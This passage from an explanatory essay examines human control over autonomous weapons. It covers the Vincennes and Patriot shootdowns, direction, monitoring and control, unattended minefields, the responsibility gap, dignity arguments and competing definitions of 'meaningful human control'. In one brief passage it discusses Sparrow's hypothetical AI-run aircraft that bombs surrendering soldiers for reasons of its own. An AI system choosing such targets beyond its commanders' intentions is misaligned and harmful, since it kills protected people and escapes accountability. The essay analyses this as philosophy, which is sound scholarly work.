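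The evidence favours Crist. Rogers had held his fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar signals that would confirm a fighter, so he was still weighing evidence. He decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft, although Crist put the final decision at less than a minute. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data. Monitoring therefore failed first, when a signal from one aircraft was attributed to another. The mistake spread because each person treated the previous person's conclusion as an observation, and the standard for judging an aircraft hostile was too loose to stop it. Control worked as intended, so the mistaken decision to fire destroyed the airliner.

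The air-warfare officer on the *Vincennes* never looked at the machine's correct output, so Kahn and colleagues are only partly right to read the case as people rejecting it. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress unconsciously bends new information to fit an expected story. Because the Patriot crews trusted their software too much and the *Vincennes* officers trusted one another too much, a general instruction to trust machines more, or to trust them less, would have made one of these accidents more likely.

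This can still happen with modern equipment. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) attributes the accident to a rapid series of mistakes on top of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy's statement, quoted by Janes, also mentions a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that people did not challenge a mistake firmly enough.

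### Can one function make up for another?

In one theory, the functions can substitute for each other. For example, if a commander limits a weapon to an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes, nobody needs to watch it closely. In a rival theory, overall control is only as good as the weakest function, so excellent orders and cameras are useless if nobody can stop the weapon.

A small calculation shows what each theory gets right. Call it a departure when an attack that began within its direction stops fitting it. People correct a departure only if they notice it and then manage to stop or change the attack in time:

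uncorrected departures = departures × (1 − share noticed × share of those stopped)

Suppose that with loose limits, 10 attacks in 1,000 go astray. If operators notice 80% of these and stop 80% of the ones they notice, they stop 64% overall and 3.6 stray attacks remain. If the limits are so tight that only one attack in 1,000 goes astray, only one remains even with nobody watching. In this example, tight direction more than makes up for the missing monitoring and control.

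Neither monitoring nor control can make up for a failure of the other. If operators notice every departure but can stop only 30% of them, they correct 30%. If the abort command never works, they correct none, even with a better camera. The share corrected can never exceed the share noticed or the share that operators can stop, whichever is smaller, so the weakest-link theory holds for this pair.

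Monitoring and control also cannot replace direction, because without limits there is no departure to detect or correct. When an operator watches a street for an hour and picks a target without any orders, direction has moved to the operator, who has decided what force is for and what its limits are.

### A rocket-defence battery

Suppose a battery protects a town from short-range rockets, and 20 arrive within 30 seconds. As on a ship under missile attack, an officer has no time to assess each one, so the crew rely on limits set in advance. The battery's automatic mode fires only at objects that rise from enemy territory, follow a rocket's arc and are headed for the town. The authorities have also closed the airspace.

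Defence against large missile attacks can work well without a person watching each interception, who would have almost nothing to add and could do harm by hesitating. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts a high level of automation against such attacks, and warns that operators who trust the system too little may not give it enough autonomy.

The limits are reliable only while the airspace stays closed, however. If a hospital sends up a helicopter, the battery could mistake it for a rocket. The two fly quite differently, but the Patriot's criteria led it to classify a Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, an error a person would not make. The battery's officer therefore needs to hear about the helicopter and be able to suspend firing. Monitoring and control are now less frequent and apply to the airspace rather than to each rocket, but each is still useless without the other.

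### An unattended minefield

An army expecting a tank attack lays anti-vehicle mines across a mountain road, maps them carefully and leaves. At first the direction may be excellent, since no civilian vehicle is within miles. Nobody is monitoring the mines or able to switch them off, but this hardly matters yet.

Monitoring matters more as time passes. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the war ends or the villagers return. The chance of this happening is about one in a million in any given ten minutes, but 64% over 20 years (1 − 0.95²⁰). Orders that make monitoring almost unnecessary for ten minutes won't protect a farmer two decades later. They can replace monitoring only if the weapon becomes harmless before the assumptions behind its limits stop being true.

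Even in those later years, a minefield on the road to a market will kill many more people than one in a remote pass, although nobody monitors or controls either. A good choice of location therefore continues to reduce the number of accidents when nobody is left to prevent them, and the weakest-link theory goes too far if it treats all unattended minefields as equally bad.

The CCW's amended protocol on mines allows a trade of this kind for anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand, letting an army rely on a time limit in place of guards. If the mines do not destroy or deactivate themselves within set times, the army must fence and mark the area, have military personnel monitor it, and clear it before leaving, unless another state's forces take over the area and the same duties.

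## Why people demand human control

People who demand human control over autonomous weapons make three claims: that such weapons will break the law, that nobody will answer for what they do, and that being selected by a machine wrongs the victim, whoever the victim is. Unattended minefields raise the same concerns. A minefield may kill a farmer long after the war that justified it, and some people would ask whom a court could try for the farmer's death. Others would object to the minefield even if it could only kill enemy soldiers, because nobody decides which soldier dies. Any one of the three claims could be true while the others are false, and they call for different kinds of human involvement.

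### Does the law require a person's judgement?

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that IHL already implicitly requires human judgement. He reasons that nobody can apply distinction or proportionality by measurement alone, because both require interpretation, and that the law assigns this interpretation to people, who may not delegate it to a machine. He concludes that a person must make an informed decision in every use of lethal force.

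The rule on civilians who join the fighting shows how much interpretation the law can involve. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and the ICRC's guidance sets three tests for this. The act must be likely to do enough harm, it must cause that harm directly, and the person must intend it to help one side against the other. A man who shoots at soldiers looting his house may meet the first two tests, but he keeps his protection because he is defending himself against unlawful violence, which does not meet the third. A camera could record the man, the gun and the soldiers without showing that he was acting in self-defence.

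The American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack it classed as unlawful. Asaro replied that programmers do well with fixed-rule problems like chess, but applying IHL means weighing conflicting readings of a situation that may change within a day. That was a fair criticism of software in 2012, but language models can now set out opposing interpretations of a rule and apply them to a set of facts. An argument based on what machines cannot do will weaken as they improve. Asaro anticipated this by treating whether a machine ought to make such decisions as a separate question from whether it can.

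The premise that the law assigns these judgements to people has some support in the text of Additional Protocol I. Article 57 places the duties to verify a target and weigh civilian harm on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". However, it also requires an attack to stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, without specifying who or what must notice this.

Opponents of a ban argue that the law requires certain results and a standard of care, but does not specify whether a human or a machine must do the computing. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics*, the legal scholar Michael Schmitt (2013) accused Human Rights Watch of confusing weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. Most weapons, such as rifles, are lawful even though people can use them unlawfully. By this reasoning, a commander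 who sends a Harpy over a crowded city may break the law, but that does not make the Harpy unlawful over an empty desert. Anderson and Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also prefer adapting the existing law of war to a ban.

Schmitt's distinction is sound, but results alone cannot show that an attack was proportionate. The rule concerns the harm an attacker expects, so an attack may be unlawful even if by luck it kills no civilians, and lawful even if it kills many whose presence nobody could have foreseen. Somebody must therefore have estimated the harm beforehand and judged it acceptable. A ship's captain can do this in advance for every object that Phalanx might fire at on an empty sea, so the law seems to require a human judgement that covers each strike, but not a separate judgement for each one.

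Asaro's stricter conclusion needs a further premise, which he draws from how courts work. He holds that nobody should accept an automated judge, however well it performs, because due process includes the right to question a rule and appeal to human understanding. This argument is persuasive for policing, where Asaro would also apply it, but it fits combat less well, because the crew of an enemy tank get no hearing before a human gunner fires at them.

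### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible only for what they control, and that to control something they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose what to do. The manual for an ordinary machine transfers control from its maker to its user by describing how the machine will behave. If a man burns down his house with a normal candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

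Responsibility for errors is hard to assign when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor. Neither the maker nor the building's owner could have predicted this. Better workmanship cannot rule out such errors, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias called this problem a "responsibility gap".

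Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned this problem into an argument against autonomous weapons:

1. In a just war, someone must be able to answer for each death. This is the least respect an enemy deserves, and without it courts could not prosecute war crimes.
2. The only candidates are the weapon's designers, the officer who sends it and the weapon itself.
3. If the weapon is autonomous enough, none of them can fairly take the blame for its choices.
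4. Using such a weapon is therefore wrong.

Sparrow asks who could be held responsible if an aircraft run by artificial intelligence bombed soldiers who had laid down their arms. In his example, the aircraft identifies the soldiers correctly and bombs them for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. He argues that blaming the designers would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do, since the designers could not foresee what the machine would learn and may have warned the army of the risk. The officer who sent the aircraft accepted a risk, as a gunner does when a shell may land off target, but unlike a shell, the aircraft chooses whom to hit. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer.

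Sparrow's argument concerns machines that form and revise their own aims, so it does not apply to today's simpler systems. A Harpy that dives on the wrong radar has no reasons of its own for doing so, and Sparrow compares existing autonomous weapons to other long-range weapons that can go astray.

Even for those machines, it is doubtful that nobody can fairly be blamed. Sparrow likens them to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too young to bear full responsibility. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison to argue against him. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them, is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it, such as letting a learner driver take a car out alone. So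 when an officer knows that a weapon is unpredictable and releases it anyway, the unpredictability increases the officer's blame.

### Commanders, states and accepted risk

The doctrine of command responsibility already makes commanders liable if they knew or should have known that subordinates would commit crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. In a 2013 UN report, Christof Heyns, then special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, doubted that commanders would understand a weapon's programming well enough to be held liable this way. The doctrine also requires a subordinate who commits a crime, which a machine cannot do. It would be simpler to treat the launch as the commander's own act.

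Prosecutors would then have to prove the commander's state of mind, because international criminal law requires intent or knowledge (Amoroso and Tamburrini, *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, 2021). The weapon in the earlier example, searching for a launcher among civilian lorries, had an 18% chance of making at least one wrong match. A commander who launches it anyway does not intend to hit a civilian lorry and does not know that the weapon will. He has taken a risk, perhaps a reckless one, and courts have differed on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Governments could close this part of the gap by making the reckless use of such weapons an offence.

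A state can also be responsible and owe compensation, even if no individual is guilty. Amoroso and Tamburrini deny that this can replace criminal trials, because compensation repairs a loss but does not condemn the act as punishment does. They cite the Nuremberg tribunal, which held that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities".

Another proposal, from Champagne and Tonkens in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, is for a person of sufficiently high standing to write a "blank check", accepting responsibility beforehand for whatever the machine does. A general who signed one would have a strong motive to insist on thorough tests. But if the weapon then failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, having volunteered would not make the general any guiltier, and punishing him would be the kind of unfairness to officers that Sparrow fears.

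Simpson and Müller divide responsibility for autonomous weapons the way engineers and officials divide it for a bridge. Public authorities set the reliability a weapon must achieve, engineers build it to that standard, and commanders use it only in the conditions it was designed for. Anyone who fails to do their part is to blame. If everyone responsible for a bridge does their part and a once-in-300-years flood brings it down, the deaths are nobody's fault. Some deaths caused by autonomous weapons would likewise be nobody's fault, and Simpson and Müller accept them if the required standard is high enough.

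These answers leave a much smaller responsibility gap than the one Sparrow described, and a similar gap remains when people decide to fire. Central Command concluded that nobody was at fault when a Patriot crew shot down the British Tornado in 2003, but investigators could ask the crew what they had seen and why they fired. Explanation is separate from blame, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) accordingly distinguish four responsibility gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and the active responsibility to prevent harm. Heyns suggested fitting autonomous weapons with recorders and reviewing the footage of every lethal use, which would help explain what happened.

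A more lasting problem is that some killings that are now crimes would be treated as malfunctions. A court can convict a soldier of murder for deliberately shooting prisoners, but if a machine shoots them despite careful design and use, there may be no culprit. As armies delegate more attacks to machines, criminal law can be applied to less of the violence in war.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

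Putting a person beside the machine to fill the gap in responsibility can put the blame on someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. It protects the technology by leaving the nearest human operator to take the blame.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but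 other people had designed the control room, put off repairing a filter that had been clogging for weeks, and told staff to cut corners when testing valves.

The army board that wanted to reprimand the Patriot director in 2003 may have made the same mistake. An officer with less than two seconds to veto an interception would be an even clearer case. Asaro warns that a poorly trained person who must quickly approve a stream of targets may be "no better than an automaton", and he considers it irresponsible to design a system that puts people in this position.

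The presence of an operator does not settle who is responsible. An inquiry needs to establish what the operator could see, how long they had to act, and whether standing orders allowed them to. If the operator lacked the information, time or authority to act, most of the blame belongs with whoever chose the display, the staffing and the time limit.

### Is it worse to be killed by a machine?

Heyns would reject a weapon that selected people to kill, even if it attacked only lawful targets and its owners accepted full liability for it. In the UN report he called this objection an overriding consideration that no level of technical competence could outweigh. He believes that any decision to take a life must be made by a person who bears the moral burden of it. "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter," he told the Human Rights Council, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges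 global pause in creation of robots*. Asaro reaches a similar conclusion from the right to life, because he regards killing without human judgement as arbitrary.

One argument for human control starts from the premise that killers owe their victims some recognition as persons, even in war. On this view, only a moral agent can give that recognition, and when a machine selects the victim, no moral agent has decided that this person should die. Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), considers the lack of human intention deeply disrespectful. Human Rights Watch objects that algorithms reduce people to data points.

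Artillery is the obvious problem for this argument. A gun crew shelling a trench cannot see the people in it, know nothing about them and may feel nothing when they die. If that is acceptable, it is hard to see why an autonomous weapon would be worse. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) concludes that the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory.

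Defenders of the argument can answer that the crew have decided to kill the people in that trench, at that moment and for a reason. The commander of an autonomous weapon has decided only that it may kill anyone who fits a description, and may not know whether such a person exists. This difference is real, but it doesn't hold for all artillery fire. Gunners sometimes fire at a crossroads at irregular intervals in case enemy troops are passing, and they know hardly more about the people they may kill than the commander does.

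Mines resemble autonomous weapons in that the victim sets the mine off and nobody decides anything at the time. Heyns and Sparrow accept the parallel. Heyns counts the lack of moral judgement among the reasons why states banned landmines, and Sparrow thinks that anti-personnel mines show a profound disrespect for individual life. Their position is consistent, but it commits them to condemning even a mine in a fenced zone that could only kill soldiers. And if mines already involve the same wrong, it is harder to explain why autonomous weapons need a new rule of their own.

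Cases where a machine would save lives are a harder problem for the dignity argument than mines are. Suppose that soldiers clearing a building would kill five residents on average, and a machine would kill two. The residents would presumably choose the machine. Someone who holds Heyns's view has to refuse them, either because dignity outweighs three lives or because the residents have no right to waive it. Few people outside philosophy would find it easy to give the residents either reason. Amanda Sharkey (2018) notes in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* that other scholars have also criticised the reliance on dignity.

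A more modest version of the argument concerns what such killing does to the people who order it. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article in an ethics journal, argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise those who use them as well as those they kill, because authorisation and routine wear down moral restraint. Heyns adds that soldiers sometimes show mercy where the law would let them kill, while a machine built to the legal minimum never would. Evidence could support or undermine these claims, since they are about how people and machines behave. They also give dignity some weight without implying that it outweighs any number of lives.

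### Could machines break the law less often than soldiers?

Arkin started from the poor record of human soldiers. People commit crimes in war out of fear, anger and revenge, none of which a machine feels. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot first to stay alive, but an army can risk sending a robot closer and having it fire only if fired upon. Heyns, though critical of these weapons, grants much of this and adds that robots do not rape. He also mentions the view that if machines complied better with the law, armies might have a duty to use them.

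In *Armed Robots* (The New Republic), Anderson and Waxman admit that nobody knows how far automation could reduce the harms of war, but think it would be morally wrong not to try. They especially oppose banning research before anyone knows what it might offer. Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues that critics compare machines with an idealised human who is calm, rational and objective, though the officers of the *Vincennes* were none of these.

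Much of the advantage that Arkin describes comes from taking the soldier out of danger, and remote control does that too. A drone pilot in another country has no need to shoot first, and can still notice that a man is surrendering. Machines also make mistakes that people would not. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite image-recognition software that mistook a school bus for an ostrich and a turtle for a rifle. Even if a machine errs less often than a soldier, a person watching it might catch some of its errors, so the fairest comparison is between a machine alone and a machine with a competent supervisor. A robot's obedience is an advantage only under a government that gives lawful orders, since a soldier can refuse an order to shoot prisoners.

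Arkin did not claim that the technology was ready. He wrote of "daunting problems", above all in getting machines to recognise targets well enough.

### What evidence would settle it

Simpson and Müller require that civilians on the other side face less risk of unjust death than they would from an all-human force, and that this risk be as low as technology allows. Testing even the first requirement would take a lot of data. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack civilians in 1% of engagements and machines in 0.5%. Researchers would need about 4,700 comparable engagements for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a conventional statistical test. They would need more if the machines' errors came in clusters because of shared software.

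Simulations and field trials could supply some of those numbers, provided they included people surrendering, wounded soldiers and an enemy trying to fool the sensors. A trial on a clear range with cooperative targets would mostly measure how well targets can be seen. Researchers would also need to run the same scenarios with soldiers on the spot, remote operators and supervised machines.

A fall in total deaths would not be enough, because it matters who carries the risk. Simpson and Müller borrow an example in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, which reduces expected deaths to 20. Another reduces them to 11 but raises the risk for a million people fivefold, to 1 in 100,000. Robots that saved their owner's soldiers by endangering foreign villagers would resemble the second policy. Figures for civilians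 and troops therefore have to be kept separate.

The number of attacks also matters. If machines cut civilian deaths from 10 to 5 per 100 attacks, but governments carry out 300 attacks instead of 100 because their own troops are safe, civilian deaths rise from 10 to 15. Heyns warned of this effect, arguing that for some operations the real alternative to an unmanned system is no attack at all, because the public would not support sending troops. In those cases, comparing the machine with human soldiers makes it look safer than it is, since the civilians would otherwise have faced no risk.

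### Which functions each argument requires

The legal argument requires human direction, monitoring and control. Proportionality depends on direction, because nobody can judge the military advantage of a strike without knowing its purpose. The duty to call off an attack if the facts change requires monitoring and control for as long as they are feasible. Where speed or jamming makes them impossible, the limits set beforehand have to be tighter.

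Assigning responsibility for an attack requires that someone with authority direct the weapon and understand what it might do, and that monitoring leave a record investigators can use. Control after launch is not essential, since a gunner is responsible for a shell even though nobody can stop it once it is fired. But it would be unfair to blame a person for failing to stop an attack if they were not given the means to stop it.

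The dignity argument requires only direction, but it requires a person to choose the particular people the weapon will attack. A veto is not enough, because an operator can let an attack go ahead without thinking about the victim. The argument requires no human direction when the target is an incoming missile, since nobody is on board.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *Filling the Empty Box*, accept all three arguments and want people to prevent disasters, answer for violations and make the moral decision in every case. A weapon can meet one of these requirements and fail another. If a crew identifies an enemy officer and fires a missile that it cannot recall, a person has chosen the target, but nobody can stop the strike if children then walk into the street. If a sentry gun selects intruders by itself while an attentive guard has time to stop it, the guard might be able to protect children,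 but the choice of whom to kill is still left to a machine.

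## What makes human control meaningful

The definition of "meaningful human control" determines whether a missile that nobody can recall, or a sentry gun that a guard can switch off, is under such control. The phrase dates only from 2013, and the people who introduced it deliberately left its content open.

### Where the phrase came from

On 23 April 2013 the organisation Article 36 hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and published a critique of British policy, *UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). The government had promised that its weapons would always operate under human control. But Article 36 pointed out in a press release, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), that some weapons in service already selected the final target. A promise of "human control"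 could therefore allow a great deal of autonomy. Article 36 wanted a legal duty to keep individual attacks under *meaningful* human control.

Within about a year, "meaningful human control" was a major theme of the CCW's first expert meeting on autonomous weapons. UNIDIR suggested that the phrase appealed because people without technical knowledge can understand it, governments on different sides might share the aim, and it can be discussed without predicting how robotics will develop. Another reason was that it leaves room for ethical concerns that technical and legal debates tend to push aside.

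The phrase "meaningful human control" also gained support because its meaning was left open. Many supporters of a ban expected autonomous weapons to fail the test, according to *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015). A government buying such weapons could endorse the same phrase if it believed its own weapons would pass.

People soon dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR noticed that speakers no longer specified whether they meant control over a weapon, over its selection of targets or over each attack. People can have one of these kinds of control without another. The crew of a Phalanx, for example, control the gun but not its choice of targets.

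### Control over each attack

Article 36's paper set three conditions:

- *Information*: the operator and the planners have adequate information about the target area, the reason for proposing a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon in that setting.
- *Action*: an operator starts the attack by a positive act.
- *Accountability*: those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its outcome.

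Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36 and coined the phrase, later developed it with the political scientist Heather Roff. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. And a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any real sense. Between these extremes they name four elements:

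1. The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
2. The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the way the technology works and the context of use.
3. A person acts while that information is still relevant, and timely intervention remains possible.
4. People are accountable to a certain standard.

Roff and Moyes require timely intervention, but they accept intervention by another system or a process as well as by a human, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology. A timer that ends a munition's search might therefore count as timely intervention.

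Roff and Moyes require human control at the tactical level, where somebody judges the particular attack, so orders from a general further up the chain of command are not enough. They add that a duty to "comply with the law" cannot replace this requirement, because governments could interpret the legal term "attack" too broadly, a concern the NGO Article 36 shares.

### Measuring against weapons already in use

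Horowitz and Scharre, two American security analysts, argued that a definition of meaningful human control is impractical if it rules out weapons that armed forces already use without controversy.

Horowitz and Scharre mainly criticized a 2014 statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics that Sharkey chaired. The statement required a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and to be able to react to any change there. It also required active thought about the attack, enough time to deliberate, and a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers have fought without a perfect view of the target since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock.

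They considered a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too distant to see. The pilot may have only seconds to decide, relies entirely on sensors and computers, and leaves the missile to steer itself. Compare a person in a closed room who presses a button whenever a light comes on, and so fires a weapon. Both act on a machine's signal. But the pilot combines the signal with knowledge of the missile, the possible targets and the wider situation to judge whether the shot is lawful, and the person in the room judges nothing. From cases like these, Horowitz and Scharre derived three components:

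1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information to ensure that what they do is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the force has trained its operators, so that people have effective control over its use.

This definition does not require anyone to be able to stop a weapon after launch, or each person to know everything about the attack. A pilot who bombs a target that others selected may rely on their work, and each of them is responsible for their own part.

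Comparing a definition with current practice keeps it realistic, but it means taking a lack of controversy as evidence of control. Armies laid anti-personnel mines for decades before most states banned them, and in 1950 this method would have counted against any definition under which mines lacked meaningful human control. The Patriot missile system's automatic mode was also accepted until it shot down two friendly aircraft.

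Horowitz and Scharre left open whether meaningful human control is a new legal requirement or only a way of ensuring that people follow the existing ones. If it is a new requirement, a weapon that complies with every current rule could still be illegal.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) borrowed the idea of "guidance control" from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had used it to explain when people are responsible for ordinary actions. They argued that the process behind the decision must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. The process fails to respond to reasons when, for example, someone with a severe fear of open spaces sees an injured stranger in the street, knows that they ought to help, and still cannot leave the house.

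Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its crew and their procedures as one decision-making system, and set two conditions for meaningful human control of that system.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. The test for this comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and depends on what would happen if the facts were different. A system that checks a target area for children tracks their presence if it would report children when any were there and would not when there were none. The system must then act on the report as the relevant people's reasons require.

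Good results do not prove tracking. In one well-known experiment, software that seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves from those of huskies had learned to recognise snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a weapon could pass every trial in the desert by recognising something that happens to accompany tanks there.

*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The condition fails if nobody meets both requirements, for example when the programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but think its use is the army's business, while the commanders accept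 responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

Tracing therefore makes training part of control. Mark Roorda, a Dutch military lawyer, had taken a view close to the Dutch government's, that commanders keep enough control by following NATO's targeting procedures. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that the person in control need not be close in time or place, but they doubt that commanders understand these weapons well enough just because a procedure requires them to. A general would have to judge, among other things, how well the software resists tampering and whether the staff could switch the weapon off quickly enough.

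A commander may know that a weapon cannot comply with the law and use it anyway to carry out an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that even this weapon is under meaningful human control, because it tracks the commander's (bad) reasons and the attack is easy to trace to the commander. They accept this result because they regard control as necessary but not sufficient for acting well. That makes sense if the aim is to know whom to prosecute, but the tracking condition does little to protect civilians until somebody specifies whose reasons count. "Reasons" could mean the considerations that actually move a commander, or those that ought to. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also found the framework ambiguous and proposed a way to resolve this.

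The two conditions have since been applied outside weapons. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) uses them for people working with robot swarms in emergencies, and extends control across design, training, deployment and review.

### Rules for different weapons and a sequence for commanders

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose if–then rules that set the required level of human control for each situation. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for (defence or attack, planned targets or new ones, people or objects), where it operates (especially whether civilians are present) and how it works (whether it loiters, learns or flies in a swarm). The "then" part assigns one of the levels on the scale they adapted from Sharkey.

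Under the proposed default, people choose the targets themselves for every weapon on which states have not agreed a rule. A government with a new weapon would therefore have to persuade other governments before reducing human control, instead of leaving them to object afterwards. But a few governments could block a sensible exception for years.

Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tried to combine the competing lists. Kwik collected statements on the subject from 2013 to 2021 by governments, organisations and scholars, and sorted them into five elements. He arranged these in the order in which a "deployer", the person who decides to use the weapon, would need them:

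1. *Awareness*: knowing the weapon, the surroundings and how the two will affect each other, including what the enemy may do in response.
2. *Weaponeering*: choosing a suitable weapon, or deciding not to use this one.
3. *Context control*: restricting the weapon's settings, area and time, or keeping a link through which an operator can supervise it.
4. *Prediction*: being able to foresee the weapon's effects.
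5. *Accountability*: being able to establish who answers for violations.

The order is Kwik's main addition. A deployer who does not know how a munition reacts to a decoy cannot predict what it will hit, and so cannot choose sensible limits. He also regards the decision not to use a weapon as the most powerful form of control, one that definitions focused on the moment of attack tend to neglect.

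Kwik argues that the rival accounts form a coherent picture when stated abstractly enough. This is true of their vocabulary, since nearly all of them mention information and accountability, but they could still lead to different judgments about a particular weapon.

### A radar moves beside a hospital

Suppose an army wants to destroy an air-defence radar mounted on a lorry in open farmland. Scouts have watched it for three weeks, and it has not moved. A well-trained commander sends a munition that can circle for two hours over 100 square kilometres and will dive on any radar of that type. It cannot detect buildings, and nobody can recall it. The commander knows a hospital is inside the search area, six kilometres from the radar.

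A loitering munition arrives while the radar is switched off. Forty minutes later, the radar's crew drive it to the hospital car park and switch it on, and the munition dives at the radar.

Two changes to the case help separate the definitions. In one, an operator has live video and can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. In the other, there is still no link, but the munition may search only the square kilometre around the original field, for ten minutes, before destroying itself. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention the danger of an enemy moving a radar close to a hospital. Apart from that point, the verdicts below are inferences from each definition's conditions.

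| Definition | Wide search, no link | Wide search, video and abort | One field, ten minutes, no link | Function it stresses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 36 (2013) | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Direction |
| ICRAC (2014) | No | Yes, if the video shows enough | No | Monitoring and control |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Probably yes | Yes | Yes | Direction |
| Roff and Moyes | No | Yes | Probably yes | Direction, with some control |
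| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No | Yes, if the operator can react in time | Yes | Monitoring |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No | Only if a person must approve the strike | Borderline | Control |
| Kwik | No | Yes | Yes | Direction |

It is unclear whether the first case meets Article 36's original conditions, because "target area" might mean the field, which the commander knew well, or all 100 square kilometres. By 2016 Roff and Moyes had added another condition, the potential for timely intervention, which the munition fails. A timer set for two hours would end the search far too late.

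Horowitz and Scharre come closest to accepting the strike. The commander made a conscious decision after three weeks of observation, and their definition does not require the ability to recall the weapon. A critic could answer that the commander should have doubted that the information was sufficient, because the radar was mobile and there was a hospital on the map. Kwik's framework supports the critic because it includes the enemy's likely response in awareness, and driving away is an obvious response for the crew of a mobile radar. The commander could also have excluded the hospital from the search area.

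By Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's criteria, the munition fails the tracking condition because it would have dived in the same way whether or not a hospital was there. It meets the tracing condition because the commander understood the weapon and accepted responsibility. The commander can therefore be held responsible, even though the weapon was not under meaningful control.

The definitions differ on whether the original attack is under meaningful human control, but nearly all of them would allow it with at least one of the changes. An army can therefore satisfy most of its critics by keeping a working link or shrinking the search, without first settling which definition is right. But the enemy may jam the link, and the munition that searches one field for ten minutes misses the radar, which may then shoot down an aircraft. The choice of definition matters most when a commander cannot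 keep a link and insists that the radar must be destroyed that day.

### Is the phrase too vague to use?

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition the phrase "meaningful human control" might become "an empty platitude". In *Magnifying human confusion* (2024), a commentary for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff complained that people had misunderstood the phrase. She wrote that it had always meant the processes and rules by which people govern weapons, not physical control, which nobody has over an arrow or a bomb after releasing it. She argued that requiring a human to pull the trigger could lead an army to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate autonomous weapon, and so kill more people.

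Roff also reported that Moyes had privately called the phrase a "political concept", meant to get governments to negotiate. She thought the debate had since become a set of "sliding goal posts".

Her correction is useful, but it does not remove the confusion. Her own paper with Moyes listed "potential for timely intervention" among the elements of control, so readers had some reason to conclude that somebody or something should be able to stop the weapon.

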